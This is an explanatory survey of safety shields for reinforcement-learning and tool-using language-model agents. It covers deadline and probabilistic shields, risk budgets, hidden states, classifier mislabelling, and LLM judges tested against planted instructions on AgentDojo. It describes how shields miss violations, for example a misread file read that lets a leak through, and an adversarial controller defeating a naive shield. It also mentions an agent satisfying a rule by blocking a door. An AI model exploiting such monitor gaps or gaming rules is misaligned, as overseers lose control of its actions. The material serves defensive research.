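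The second experiment used Overcooked-AI, a simulation in which two agents cook together. The added rule required them to keep making soups from a particular recipe. The game graphs had between 68,000 and 2.2 million states. Computing a shield took up to about an hour and was done once, before deployment. This experiment measured computation time, and the paper relies on the similarity to the grid worlds for the effect on behaviour.

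The third experiment used LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft with continuous motion. The researchers trained a policy to land safely anywhere, then used shields to direct it to a randomly placed pad. They tested 200 random starting conditions.

| Shield | Landings on the pad | Average steps to land on the pad |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5% | 5,868 |
| Safety only | 31% | 8,082 |
| STARs | 87% | 4,650 |

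The safety shield was meant to stop the lander from leaving the area or touching down beside the pad, but it could not move the lander towards the pad. STARs could, which probably explains both the higher success rate and the shorter flights. The 87% figure is for a well-chosen γ.

The formal guarantee does not apply to this experiment because the shield's model of the lander is inaccurate. The lander's state has eight dimensions, but the model keeps only its horizontal and vertical position on a 60 × 60 grid. The model also wrongly assumes that each control action moves the lander by exactly one cell. The lander missed the pad in 26 of the 200 runs, failures that the template would have ruled out if the model had been correct. The result is still good evidence that a crude model can guide an agent usefully.

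Adding more possible environment moves to the model makes a safety shield sound, but it would not be enough for a liveness shield, which also relies on the model's assumptions about progress. The model must therefore not include progress that the real lander can't make. An earlier version of *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) leaves building such models to future work.

The closest earlier method, a 2019 shield by Avni and others, minimises a weighted sum of two long-run costs, one for poor performance and one for overriding the controller. According to Anand and colleagues, it has a fixed enforcement parameter, doesn't use the policy's probabilities and can't adapt to new rules during a run. But it computes the best shield for the chosen weights, while a STARs operator has to find a good γ by experiment. The two methods' performance hasn't been compared directly because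 the 2019 tool isn't publicly available.

### Replacing "eventually" with a deadline

The simplest alternative is to replace "erase eventually" with "erase within k steps". The deadline version is a safety property, so the algorithm for safety games produces a maximally permissive shield. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues study such deadline rules, which they call bounded-liveness properties, for Simplex, a framework that engineers first used to upgrade running control systems safely.

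Any shield that surely enforces "erase eventually" must limit how long the agent can go without erasing after each read, so a deadline is a smaller departure from liveness than it may seem. Suppose the shield allowed arbitrarily long continuations without an e after some read. There are finitely many letters, so at least one of them begins arbitrarily long continuations of this kind. Repeating the argument gives a second letter, a third and so on, which together form an infinite trace without an e that the shield allows. The limit may differ from one read to the next, and in the STARs example it depends on γ and θ. The designer must therefore either state a limit in the rule or accept one that follows from the shield's settings.

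The version with an explicit deadline needs more states. The automaton for "erase eventually" has two, while the one for "erase within k steps" needs k states to count down, plus "empty" and "violated". One countdown is manageable, but with several, the state counts multiply. If ten kinds of records each have their own deadline of 100 steps, there are 101^10 combinations, or about 10^20, before counting the environment's states. Without deadlines there are only 2^10 = 1,024.

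To enforce a deadline, the shield must also be able to insert the action itself, in this case by calling the erase function. If it could only refuse everything except e at the last permitted step, the agent might never propose e, and the record would remain. If erasing takes several steps, the shield must start early enough to finish. Insertion works for a fixed command but not for "eventually give the customer a correct answer", because the shield can't write the answer.

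### What an arbitrary deadline costs

If k is too small, the shield interrupts work that would have been acceptable. It may erase a record while the assistant still needs it, and the assistant may then read the record again and lose it again. Short deadlines can also create conflicts between rules that are otherwise compatible. Suppose the assistant must back up each record and then erase it, and each task takes two steps. The assistant can meet a three-step deadline for either task alone but not for both, although it can do both eventually.

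If k is too large, the shield permits unwanted delays. With a plain deadline, the shield also intervenes only at the last moment, so an agent that never erases records by itself will keep each one for the full k steps. STARs makes early erasure more likely, although its final limit may be much later. A limit counted in steps also doesn't set a limit in real time, since a hundred tool calls may take a minute or a week.

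The size of the game gives a less arbitrary deadline. Suppose the assistant can be in m different states while it holds a record. A memoryless strategy that guarantees the erase must reach it within m steps, because returning to the same state would create a loop that could continue forever. A deadline of m therefore excludes no memoryless winning strategy. Bernet and colleagues extend this idea to all parity games by counting visits to states with unfavourable colours, though the resulting safety game can be exponentially larger than the original. The number m also doesn't reflect how long the organisation can tolerate an unerased record. If there is a real limit, such as a legal retention period, it is the better deadline, and "eventually" was too weak a rule.

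Deadlines are least suitable for events that only the environment can produce. A shield can't force a human to approve a request, whether within a hundred steps or eventually. One option is to make the agent's duties conditional on the environment's cooperation, so that the agent must keep completing requests if approvals keep coming. Krishna, Mallik and Suman (2026) point out two flaws in the usual strategies for such conditional rules in *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games*. The agent can satisfy the rule by preventing the environment from cooperating, as when a cleaning robot blocks a door and then has no duty to clean the rooms. It may also abandon all its duties when a single door stays shut.

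Their alternative method uses the run so far to estimate which events will keep recurring, and increasingly favours the strategy that achieves the most under those conditions. If the gaps between recurring events have an upper bound, even an unknown one, the estimates converge to the truth. In tests, the method settled on the right strategy within a few hundred steps. The estimate can still be wrong at any particular moment, because a long gap may come before the next approval.

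## What if the environment is random, unknown or partly hidden?

A shield that treats the environment as an opponent blocks every action that could lead to an unavoidable violation, however unlikely that outcome is. This can leave the agent with very few allowed actions, because in many environments almost every action carries a small risk. If the designer can estimate how likely the environment's moves are, the shield can instead keep the probability of a violation below a limit.

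### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) models an environment that responds at random. It has a finite set of states, a start state, a set of actions and a function P, where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy chooses the actions, and its choices may be random and may depend on the whole history.

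To check a rule, we take the product of the MDP and the rule's automaton, as in the two-player game, but its transitions now have probabilities. Action a leads from the pair (s, q) to (s′, q′) with probability P(s, a, s′), where q′ is the state the automaton moves to from q when it reads the letter for s′. Letters belong to states here, so each state must record the latest event. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) shows that the probability of breaking a safety rule is the probability that the product ever reaches a violated state. An algorithm can compute this in time polynomial in the size of the product.

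Suppose the office assistant reads private records while automatic forwarding is on. After each read, the mail server sends the record outside with probability 0.001. Otherwise an approval arrives and the automaton returns to its clean state. The shield from the two-player game blocks all these reads.

### Blocking actions above a risk threshold

The simplest probabilistic shield computes a risk for each action in each state. The risk is the probability of a violation if the agent takes this action and then follows the safest possible policy. The shield allows an action if its risk does not exceed a threshold. In the example, each read has a risk of 0.1% because the assistant can stop reading afterwards. A shield with a threshold of 1% therefore allows each read.

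*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* presents TempestPy, a Python library for building such shields. The user supplies a model of the environment, a safety property and a threshold. The library computes all the risks once, before training, and then restricts the agent to the allowed actions. If every action in a state exceeds the threshold, it allows the least risky ones. The user can change the threshold without recomputing the risks. The library stores every state of the model explicitly, so it only works for small models.

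In one test, an agent had to cross slippery tiles next to lava. Over five training runs per setting, agents with shield thresholds of 1% or 0.1% earned high rewards early in training and rarely fell into the lava. An unshielded agent also learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training. In another test, with a patrolling opponent and a threshold of zero, the shielded agent soon learned to reach its goal, while the unshielded one never learned to avoid the opponent reliably.

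### Small risks add up

A threshold on each action doesn't limit the risk of a whole run. If the assistant makes n reads and each one independently causes a leak with probability 0.001, the probability of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999^n.

| Reads | Probability of at least one leak |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

The shield allows every one of these reads because the risk of a single read is a tenth of the shield's threshold. The shield calculates each risk as if the agent will follow the safest policy from the next step on, but at the next step it allows another risky action.

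The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) also does not account for the risk that a run has already taken. In the paper's simulation of an aircraft avoiding another plane, the risk threshold was 5%, but the trained policies were unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, partly because the shield often found no action below the threshold and had to use its fallback.

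### Why a shield can't judge a policy from one run

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that a shield cannot always both keep every agent's total risk within a limit and avoid interfering with policies already within that limit. For every limit strictly between 0 and 1, they construct a five-state MDP in which no shield has both properties. With a limit of zero, the classical shield has both.

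Their proof works as follows for a risk limit of 50%. Suppose the assistant receives task A or task B with equal probability, and each task has a shortcut that is certain to leak a record. A policy that takes the shortcut in only one of the tasks has a risk of 50%, which is acceptable, but a policy that takes both shortcuts has a risk of 100%. When the assistant receives task A and proposes the shortcut, the shield can't determine what the assistant would have done in task B. If the shield blocks the shortcut, it interferes with the acceptable policy that takes only the shortcut in task A. If it allows the shortcut, it must block the one in task B to stay within the limit, which interferes with the acceptable policy that takes only that one.

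Heck and colleagues study two ways to handle the missing information. An optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible in the branches it didn't reach. It adds up the extra risk along the current run and allows only the safest actions once the total would exceed the limit. This shield never interferes with an acceptable policy, but it allows some unacceptable ones. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the other branches. It guarantees that the risk stays within the limit, but in the experiments it was as restrictive as a classical shield.

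A saturated shield is a compromise that guarantees risk stays within the limit but couldn't allow any further policy without losing that guarantee. In the example, one saturated shield allows the shortcut in task A and another allows it in task B. Heck and colleagues prove that saturated shields always exist. To approach one, they start with the classical shield and go through a log of the agent's proposals, adding each to the allowed choices if even the riskiest policy that the enlarged shield allows would stay within the limit. The order matters because an early addition can use up allowed risk that a more useful action needs later.

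The log can also grow while the agent works, but then the shield must change only between episodes. If it changed during an episode, it would allow the shortcut in whichever of tasks A and B came first. The total risk would then be 100%, even though each version of the shield is safe.

The next table gives results for a simulated delivery drone that pursued its reward without regard to safety. The limit was 20%. The per-action shield restricts how much risk a single action may add.

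| Shield | Probability of a violation | Share of actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 100% |
| Classical | 0% | 21% |
| Per-action | 24% | about 100% |
| Built from a log in advance | 20% | 66% |
| Built between episodes | 16% | 54% |
| Built from a log, without memory of the run | 5% | 24% |

The per-action shield had almost no effect here. In a larger drone environment, it allowed more actions than the new shields and stayed within the limit, but it wasn't guaranteed to stay within it. The new shields handled at least 700 decisions per second and needed less than 500 MB of extra memory. Their guarantee holds only if the designer knows the MDP exactly, including its probabilities.

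### Giving each run a risk budget

The impossibility result applies to shields that receive only the history and the agent's current choice. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid it by asking the agent for more information. The run starts with a budget equal to the permitted probability of a violation. With each action, the agent also declares how much budget it wants in each possible next state. If the current budget is y and the agent assigns v(s′) to state s′, the shield requires

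Σ P(s, a, s′)·v(s′) ≤ y,

where the sum is over all possible next states s′. The budget for a state must also be at least the lowest risk achievable from there, so a violated state always needs a budget of 1.

The expected budget therefore never increases. Since every violated run has a budget of 1, the probability of a violation can't exceed the initial budget. In the example with two tasks, an agent can take the shortcut in task A by assigning a budget of 1 to that task and 0 to task B, which averages to the permitted 50%. The budget of 0 commits the agent to avoiding violations in task B, which is the information the shield lacked before.

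A budget of 1% allows the assistant exactly ten reads with forwarding on. It must then switch forwarding off before reading anything else.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that follows their shield respects the limit, and that a shielded agent can earn as much reward as the best safe policy, apart from an error that vanishes if the lowest achievable risks are exact. The second result requires that the shield's simplified model doesn't merge histories that differ in the full environment. The shield also has to store the budget, which can take any value between 0 and 1. A shield with finitely many states therefore has to round the budget down, though never below the lowest achievable risk, and will sometimes block an action slightly too early.

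Goodall and Belardinelli use a simpler method that doesn't require the agent to divide up a budget. Their system, RECREG, trains one policy for the task and a backup policy that minimises the risk of a violation. Each step t has a risk limit ε_t, and these limits add up to at most ε, the limit for the whole run. The shield allows an action if the risk of taking it and then following the backup policy is below ε_t. Otherwise, the backup policy acts.

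The number of reads the shield allows depends on how the limits are set. With ε = 1% and 1,000 equal steps, each step gets 0.001%, so the shield never allows a read, which carries a risk of 0.1%. For runs of unlimited length, Goodall and Belardinelli suggest ε_t = 6ε/(π²(t + 1)²), counting from t = 0. The first three limits are then about 0.61%, 0.15% and 0.07%, so the assistant can read only in the first two steps. They also describe a running budget that subtracts only the immediate risk of each action and adjusts for the run having stayed safe so far. With this budget, the assistant again gets ten reads.

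Their theorem that the run's risk stays below ε needs a correction, because the risk is bounded by the backup policy's risk at the start plus the sum of the step limits. The theorem assumes only that the starting risk is below ε and that the step limits add up to at most ε, so the two together can exceed ε. Suppose ε is 4% and a run has two steps with limits of 2% each. The first step carries an unavoidable risk of 3%, so the backup policy acts. If the run survives, the shield may allow an action with a risk of 1.9% at the second step, which brings the total to about 4.8%. The theorem is correct as stated if the backup policy can avoid all risk from the start. Otherwise, the designer should subtract the policy's starting risk from ε before dividing the rest among the steps.

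The two budget methods have been compared on four small tasks with known probabilities. ProbShield is an earlier version of the method that divides the budget among next states.

| Task | Required probability of safety | RECREG: safety / reward | ProbShield: safety / reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 0.96 | 0.951 / −21.4 | 0.990 / −26.0 |
| Bridge crossing | 0.95 | 1.000 / 1.00 | 0.978 / 0.93 |
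| Colour bomb | 0.99 | 0.997 / 26.3 | 0.985 / 19.0 |
| Mini Pac-Man | 0.99 | 0.997 / 0.995 | 0.993 / 0.966 |

Each method fell short of the required safety level once, by no more than the reported margin of error. RECREG earned more reward on every task, although ProbShield excludes fewer good policies in theory. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the difference in reward to ProbShield's larger set of choices, which makes learning harder.

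### When nobody knows the probabilities

A designer who doesn't know the probabilities can estimate them from data, but estimating the probability of a rare event takes a lot of data. Suppose someone observes 1,000 reads, and the mail server never sends a record outside after any of them. A standard 95% confidence interval for the probability of a leak per read extends up to 0.37%. At that rate, another 1,000 reads would cause at least one leak with a probability of 97.5%. Showing with the same confidence that 1,000 reads carry a total risk of at most 1% would take about 367,000 observed reads without a leak.

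Hamel-De le Court and colleagues account for this uncertainty in their shield. Their model, a robust MDP, has a set of possible probability distributions for each state and action instead of a single one. The shield's budget condition must hold for every distribution in the set. If the sets contain the true probabilities with 95% confidence, the true risk of every shielded policy is within the limit with the same confidence. The method also needs to rule out transitions that have never occurred in the data, so the designer must know either which transitions are possible or a lower bound on the probability of each possible transition.

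The tests covered two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pac-Man, with 10 to 20,000 samples for each state and action. A shield that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often violated the limit with few or moderately many samples. The robust shields stayed within the limit but earned less reward at first. For one version of Pac-Man, no shield could meet the limit until there was more data. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, too few to measure small risks precisely, so the guarantee rests mainly on the proof.

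RECREG can also work with estimated probabilities, or learn the risks directly without a model. When it uses an estimated model, its guarantee requires many visits to every state and action. The guarantee also assumes that any excessive risk shows up within a fixed number of steps, as when a submarine runs out of oxygen. The theorem's confidence level falls with each step, so if the chance of error per step is fixed, the guarantee becomes meaningless over a long enough run. Without a model, the guarantee applies only once learning has converged.

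Goodall and Belardinelli also tried a version with neural networks on the video game Seaquest. One rule required the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver, which takes an automaton with 31 states. The agent earned more reward than the alternatives and had a low violation rate, but the formal guarantee depends on the accuracy of the learned model.

All these methods need data, and collecting it can be dangerous. Brorholt and colleagues therefore update the shield while the agent learns. They assume the possible transitions are known but not their probabilities. Every 1,000 episodes, their algorithm estimates intervals for the probabilities and computes a new shield.

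A cautious shield can prevent the agent from collecting the data that would show an action to be safe, so the algorithm ignores the shield and takes a random action in 5% of steps. In two of the five test environments, agents that explored only within the shield missed better routes. Because the random actions are unshielded, the method gives no safety guarantee during training.

Cautious estimates didn't always make the final policy safer either. In the aircraft simulation, the agent settled on a familiar route because the shield had wide intervals for the alternatives and so rated them as more dangerous. A shield that used optimistic estimates for unfamiliar actions let the agent discover safer routes.

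### When part of the state is hidden

So far, the shield has always observed the current state. Suppose an administrator may have switched forwarding on, and the shield can't read the setting. The shield can then track the set of states the environment may be in, much as the automaton for the good prefixes tracks a set of states. After each action, the new set contains every state the action could have led to, except those the new observation rules out.

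If the assistant starts clean, the set of possible states is {"clean, off", "clean, on"}. The shield has to block a read because forwarding may be on. If the assistant switches forwarding off, only "clean, off" remains and the shield can allow the read, as long as the administrator can't switch forwarding back on before an approval arrives.

A model with n states has 2^n − 1 non-empty sets of states, and all of them can occur. Suppose a private record is in one of n folders, and the assistant may share a folder only if the record isn't in it. Each time the assistant searches a folder without finding the record, the shield removes that folder from the set of folders that could contain it. Depending on which folders the assistant searches, any non-empty set can remain. With 30 folders, there are more than a billion possible sets.

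The shield needs only 30 bits to store the current set, but deciding in advance which sets are safe takes a lot of computation, because the algorithm for safety games now has to run on sets of states. Checking each state separately isn't enough. Suppose a record is about to go out from one of two mailboxes, and the assistant doesn't know which one and has time to freeze only one. Each state is safe on its own, because the assistant could prevent the leak if it knew which mailbox to freeze, but the set of both is unsafe because it might freeze the wrong one.

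This method guarantees that no violation occurs. If the designer accepts a small probability of violation, the shield must also track the probability of each state. These probabilities can take infinitely many values, so finite memory may no longer be enough to store them exactly.

### Liveness with hidden states

For liveness properties, hidden states can make even basic questions undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers them correctly in every case. Baier, Bertrand and Größer proved the original result in *On Decision Problems for Probabilistic Büchi Automata* (2008), which studies automata that choose their next state at random. They showed that no algorithm can decide whether some infinite input makes such an automaton visit accepting states infinitely often with positive probability. Such an automaton is an MDP with completely hidden states, and its input is a fixed plan of actions,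 so the same question is undecidable for MDPs with hidden states.

The answer to this question can depend on exact probabilities, so knowing the set of possible states isn't enough. Suppose a plan makes infinitely many attempts at something, and each attempt may fail permanently. If the failure probabilities are 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, there is a positive probability that no attempt ever fails. If each attempt fails with probability 1/4, one is certain to fail eventually. The set of possible states can be the same in both cases.

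An algorithm can determine whether a policy can make a hidden event occur infinitely often with probability 1, but not whether a policy can make it occur only finitely often with probability 1. If the environment is an opponent and the policy must obey the rule in every run, an algorithm can determine whether such a policy exists for any omega-regular rule.

Chatterjee, Chmelík and Tracol proved in 2013 that the undecidable questions above become decidable, in exponential time, if the policy may use only finite memory. This is useful for shields, which have finite memory anyway. However, a "no" answer may mean only that every successful policy needs infinite memory.

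### Delayed observations

A delayed observation also leaves the shield with a set of possible states. If the delay is d steps, the shield can compute which states the environment may be in now from the state d steps ago and the actions taken since. With n states and k actions, it has to store at most n·k^d combinations of a state and an action sequence.

In the hot-water tank example from the section on computing shields, if readings arrive three seconds late while the valve is closed, the tank may hold three litres less than the latest reading. The shield therefore has to open the valve at a reading three litres higher than before.

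*Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) extends classical shields to handle delayed observations and tests them in a grid world and a driving simulator. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023) gives two strategies for choosing corrections that keep the shield's interference low. It leaves delays in probabilistic environments to future work.

### What a stronger guarantee costs

The experiments by Brorholt and colleagues show how much a safer shield can reduce an agent's reward. In one environment, the agent earns rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well and must not crash into it. The researchers kept the shield's threshold at 5% and varied how many steps ahead it calculated the risk.

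| Steps ahead | Average reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24.6 | 47% |
| 25 | 22.2 | 22% |
| 50 | 19.4 | 13% |
| 100 | 8.3 | 4% |
| 200 | 1.2 | 1.5% |

In another environment, the agent chose between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, each 100 steps long. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, it took the dangerous road, and 40% of episodes were unsafe. With a lookahead of 100 steps, it took the safe road, and its reward fell from 9.6 to 5.1.

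A designer who wants a guarantee for the whole run has to accept some limitation. The classical shield blocks every action with an avoidable risk. A saturated shield rules out some acceptable policies, and a budget shield requires an agent that can plan its own risk. If the probabilities are unknown, the designer also needs enough data to bound them. For the office assistant, the classical shield is the better choice, because switching forwarding off before each read removes the risk and barely limits what the assistant can do. A risk budget makes more sense for a drone in strong wind, because it can't fly without some risk.

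Probabilities are also a poor model of an attacker, who can wait for the one moment when a leak is possible. TempestPy can compute risks for games that combine random events with an opponent. A designer can therefore assign probabilities to the wind or the mail server and still assume worst-case behaviour from anyone who might plant instructions in an email.

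## What happens when the shield misreads an event?

A shield's guarantee covers only the letters it reads, so one wrong letter can let a forbidden action through even if the automaton is correct. So far we have assumed that the labelling function, which maps real events to letters, makes no mistakes. For a language-model agent, this function must reduce tool calls, their arguments and pages of free text to a few letters, some of which depend on what the text means.

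### Exact and judged letters

A program can work out some letters directly from the fields of a tool call, for example by comparing an email's recipient with a list of the organisation's own addresses, or a file's path with a list of protected folders. The rules in *AgentLTL* (2026) refer to typed tool signatures, so the recorded call and its response determine whether a condition holds.

Other letters require judgement. Ray's email and payments assistant must not send personal data to anyone outside an approved list. The shield can check the recipient exactly, but whether the email contains personal data depends on its meaning, so a fallible classifier has to decide. Many harms depend on meaning in this way. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* applied rules about types of action to 571 recorded agent runs, and the rules flagged 24% of the unsafe runs and 16% of the safe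 ones. Most of the unsafe runs involved content, such as misinformation or unsafe advice, that can't be detected from the sequence of tool calls.

The classifier is often another language model. In MENTOR, the shield for company manuals, Anand and colleagues use a "labeler" model that reads each free-text tool output and picks at most one label from a short list. For example, it turns a reply about a route into "at least 500 km". The rest of the shield works deterministically from that label. Small commercial models labelled well enough in their tests. Open-weights models struggled, although a small one could match the commercial models after fine-tuning. TemporalGuard, which the survey *SoK* (2026) describes, similarly turns conversation messages into true-or-false statements before it checks temporal rules.

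Letters that need no judgement can still be wrong if the program that assigns them is badly written. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* assigned types to tools by searching their names for keywords. The search got 47 of 54 hand-labelled tool names exactly right. An early version used "ack" as a keyword for approval, which also matched unrelated tools for the chat program Slack, and it mistook some read-only tools for approvals or payments. Fixing these errors, without changing the rules, raised the share of successful attacks that the rules flagged from 61.6% to 70.1% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with planted instructions.

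### How one missed read causes a leak

Suppose the office assistant opens a file called "notes" that contains a customer's medical details, and the classifier labels the event o instead of r.

| Event | True letter | True state | Shield's letter | Shield's state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| opens the file | r | tainted | o | clean |
| writes a summary | o | tainted | o | clean |
| emails the summary to a supplier | s | violated | s | clean |

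The shield follows its table correctly and allows the email, because a send from the clean state is harmless.

In the algebraic test for safety, u ≤ v meant that replacing v with u never turns a compliant trace into a violation. So when u ≤ v, a shield that misreads u as v may block too much but never allows a violation, while one that misreads v as u may allow one. The office letters satisfy a ≤ o ≤ r and a ≤ o ≤ s.

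| Mistake | Possible consequence |
|---|---|
| r read as o | a later send leaks the record |
| s read as o | the send itself leaks a record |
| o read as a | the shield treats an uncleared record as cleared |
| a read as o | the agent has to ask for approval again |
| o read as r | the agent needs an unnecessary approval |
| o read as s | the shield blocks a harmless action while tainted |

A designer can therefore choose the larger letter whenever the classifier is unsure. The letters r and s are not comparable, so neither is a safe choice for a script that might read a record or might upload one. The shield can treat such a script as a send followed by a read, since the element sr is larger than both. A designer can also replace judged letters with exact ones. If reading any file in the personnel and customer folders counts as r, the shield doesn't need to classify the contents, but it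 will require approval for some harmless files. It would also miss private data saved elsewhere.

The rule also determines how long a mistake lasts. A correctly recognised read or approval (r or a) leads to the same state from clean and from tainted, so it corrects any earlier error in the shield's state. A missed read therefore causes a leak only if a send comes before the next recognised read or approval. The spot-check rule from the section on finite algebras, under which every tenth message needs an approval, has no letter that resets the state in this way, so one missed message shifts the shield's count for the rest of the run.

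A shield for an agent with imperfect sensors can store a probability for each state instead of relying on a single letter. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) takes a shield that assumes perfect perception and computes the probability that it would allow each action. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) reports fewer unsafe outcomes than with shields that assume perfect perception, though a shield can leave the agent with no permitted action.

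### Reducing a transcript to a few facts

A language model can base its next action on the whole transcript, which has no fixed maximum length. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) replaces the transcript with a short list of Boolean predicates, true-or-false facts chosen by an engineer, such as "the agent holds write capability" and "an irreversible call has executed". With b predicates, there are at most 2^b states. The actions are types of tool call, and one of them, HALT, hands control to a human.

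Their main assumption is that the rest of the transcript adds nothing. If h is the transcript, s the current state and a the action, then

P(next state | h, a) = P(next state | s, a).

Under this assumption, Baheri and Wei's state must contain enough information to predict how the environment will respond, whereas an automaton state such as "tainted" only has to determine which continuations obey the rule. Suppose the predicates track whether the office assistant holds an uncleared record, but not whether automatic forwarding is on. The chance of a leak then depends on a setting that someone may have changed hundreds of steps earlier. The assumption can also fail if the action type omits an important argument, such as the path of the file to delete.

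Baheri and Wei also cover the case where two transcripts with the same state have slightly different probabilities for the next state. If the sum of the absolute differences never exceeds η, the bound on the risk of a T-step run rises by at most Tη/2. With T = 10 and η = 0.02, this limit is already 10 percentage points.

The method works from ordinary logs, the predicates and a list of possible outcomes for each call. Like the robust shields in the previous section, it computes the highest risk under any transition probabilities that fit the data. If the logs contain too few examples of an action in some state, it assumes that any listed outcome could follow with any probability. The method then forbids actions until the worst-case risk is within the limit. This bound holds for every controller that obeys the shield, so an operator can replace the language model without computing a new certificate.

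The researchers tested a shield in a simulated file system, using logs in which nothing dangerous had happened. A simpler shield, which treated the estimated probabilities as exact, certified zero risk, but an adversarial controller caused harm every time. The robust shield forbade 4.2% of state-action combinations, and the adversary caused no harm.

They then ran seven controllers, one scripted agent and six language models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, behind the same shield for 150 episodes each. The share of unsafe episodes ranged from zero to 84.7% without the shield, and none of the 1,050 shielded episodes was unsafe. The 7-billion-parameter model kept its success rate of 55.3%. A 3-billion-parameter model improved from 3.3% to 38.7%, because when the shield blocked a premature request, the model went back for the confirmation it had skipped.

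These results don't show what happens when the shield misreads an event, because it could determine the predicates exactly from the simulation. If a classifier supplied a predicate, the certificate would bound only the probability of reaching a state that the classifier labels unsafe, and harm could still occur in a state that it wrongly labels safe.

Baheri and Wei tested whether their predicates were sufficient by checking whether the previous state helped to predict the next one, given the current state and action. In the file system's logs, they found no evidence that it did. When they deleted the predicate for confirmation, the test detected a dependence on the previous state in four of the seven combinations of state and action that had enough data. They point out that the test can show that a set of predicates is insufficient, but can't prove that it is sufficient.

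### Misses and false blocks

Ray's theorem on enforceable rules assumes that the answers to yes-or-no questions are always correct, but his statistical results do not. In those results, a judge, usually a language model, gives each proposed action a risk score, and the gate blocks the action if the score reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the gate allow fewer violations (misses) but block more compliant actions (false blocks).

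Ray's Theorem 2 applies a classical result by Neyman and Pearson to the trade-off between false blocks and misses. For a single decision, a shield makes the fewest false blocks at a given miss rate by ranking actions by how much more likely its information would be for a violation than for a compliant action, and blocking those that rank highest. No combination of rules that use the same information can do better, so improving the trade-off requires better information, such as the history of the run.

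In one of Ray's simulations, the scores of compliant actions follow a normal distribution with mean 0, and those of violations follow one with mean 2.5, both with standard deviation 1. The best possible gate then has these error rates:

| Violations missed | Compliant actions blocked |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 1% | 43% |
| 0.25% | 62% |

The last row matters for long runs because the risk of a miss accumulates, like the small risks in the previous section. To keep the chance of missing at least one of 20 violating proposals below 5%, the gate needs a miss rate of about 0.25% or lower.

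A judge's quality is often measured by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random violation gets a higher score than a random compliant action, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The simulated judge has an AUC of 0.96, but it still blocks a fifth of compliant actions when its threshold is set to miss 5% of violations.

### A certificate that can block everything

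A designer usually doesn't know the distribution of scores, so has to set the threshold from examples. Suppose we have n known violations and set the threshold at the k-th lowest of their scores. If a new violation resembles the known ones, it is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. It therefore scores below the threshold, and gets through the shield, with probability at most k/(n + 1). We choose the largest k that keeps this fraction within the target.

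For a run of H steps with a total risk limit δ, Ray's Theorem 4 uses the target δ/H at each step. The guarantee is an average over possible sets of examples, and it doesn't require knowing the score distribution. With n known violations, if 1/(n + 1) is above the target, no k is small enough and the gate has to block everything. A total risk limit of 5% therefore needs at least 19 known violations for a single step and 399 for 20 steps. Calibrating on whole episodes avoids dividing δ by H, but the example episodes must then resemble those in deployment.

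Ray tested 23 judges on 132 items from AgentDojo. Their AUCs ranged from .660 to .858, and larger models were not consistently better. At a 5% target, every calibrated threshold blocked everything because the sample was too small. It had only 35 violations, and each calibration used half of them. At a 10% target, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of compliant items.

The judges scored only the instruction text of 97 user tasks and 35 attackers' goals, without tool calls, arguments, tool outputs or history. An attacker's goal can look like an ordinary request when nothing shows who made it, so the test may underrate judges that would have this context in practice. On a separate set of 60 labelled actions, which included tool calls, a judge with 7 billion parameters reached an AUC of .98. At a 10% target, it missed 6.4% of violations and blocked 3% of compliant actions,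 but this set was small and hand-picked.

Another of Ray's tests shows how much context matters. He built 123 pairs with identical tool calls and text, varying only whether the instruction came from the user or a tool's output. The 7-billion-parameter judge rated the unauthorised version, where the instruction came from a tool's output, as riskier in almost every pair. It scored .967, where guessing gives .5. A 3-billion-parameter judge scored .561, and a half-billion-parameter judge scored exactly .5.

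### Blocking changes what the agent does next

A test on recorded, unshielded runs can't show how an agent reacts to being blocked. Suppose two versions of the office assistant each propose sending a file, which may be a violation, and in every unshielded run their next action is harmless. After a block, one gives up, while the other tries to upload the same file to a website. Their unshielded runs are identical and the judge gives them identical scores, but the second needs a stricter shield. Ray's Proposition 2 constructs such a pair formally, so no method can always determine the best trade-off from unshielded runs and judge scores alone.

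If the designer has a finite model of the agent's reactions, a linear program can compute the best trade-off (Theorem 3). The gate tracks the probabilities of the hidden states, and it may have to pick one of two fixed strategies at random at the start of each episode. In Ray's two-step example, a retry always gets the same low score, but it is much more likely to be a violation if the blocked proposal had a high score. At a 5% risk limit, a gate that also uses the earlier score blocks an average of 0.55 compliant proposals per episode, compared with 0.86 for a gate that uses only the current score and step, and 1.14 for one with a single fixed threshold.

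Ray also ran a 7-billion-parameter agent on AgentDojo with a gate in place, for 949 episodes per condition. The judges were small models too.

| Judge | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| 3 billion parameters, threshold 0.5 | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |
| 7 billion parameters, threshold 0.7 | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |

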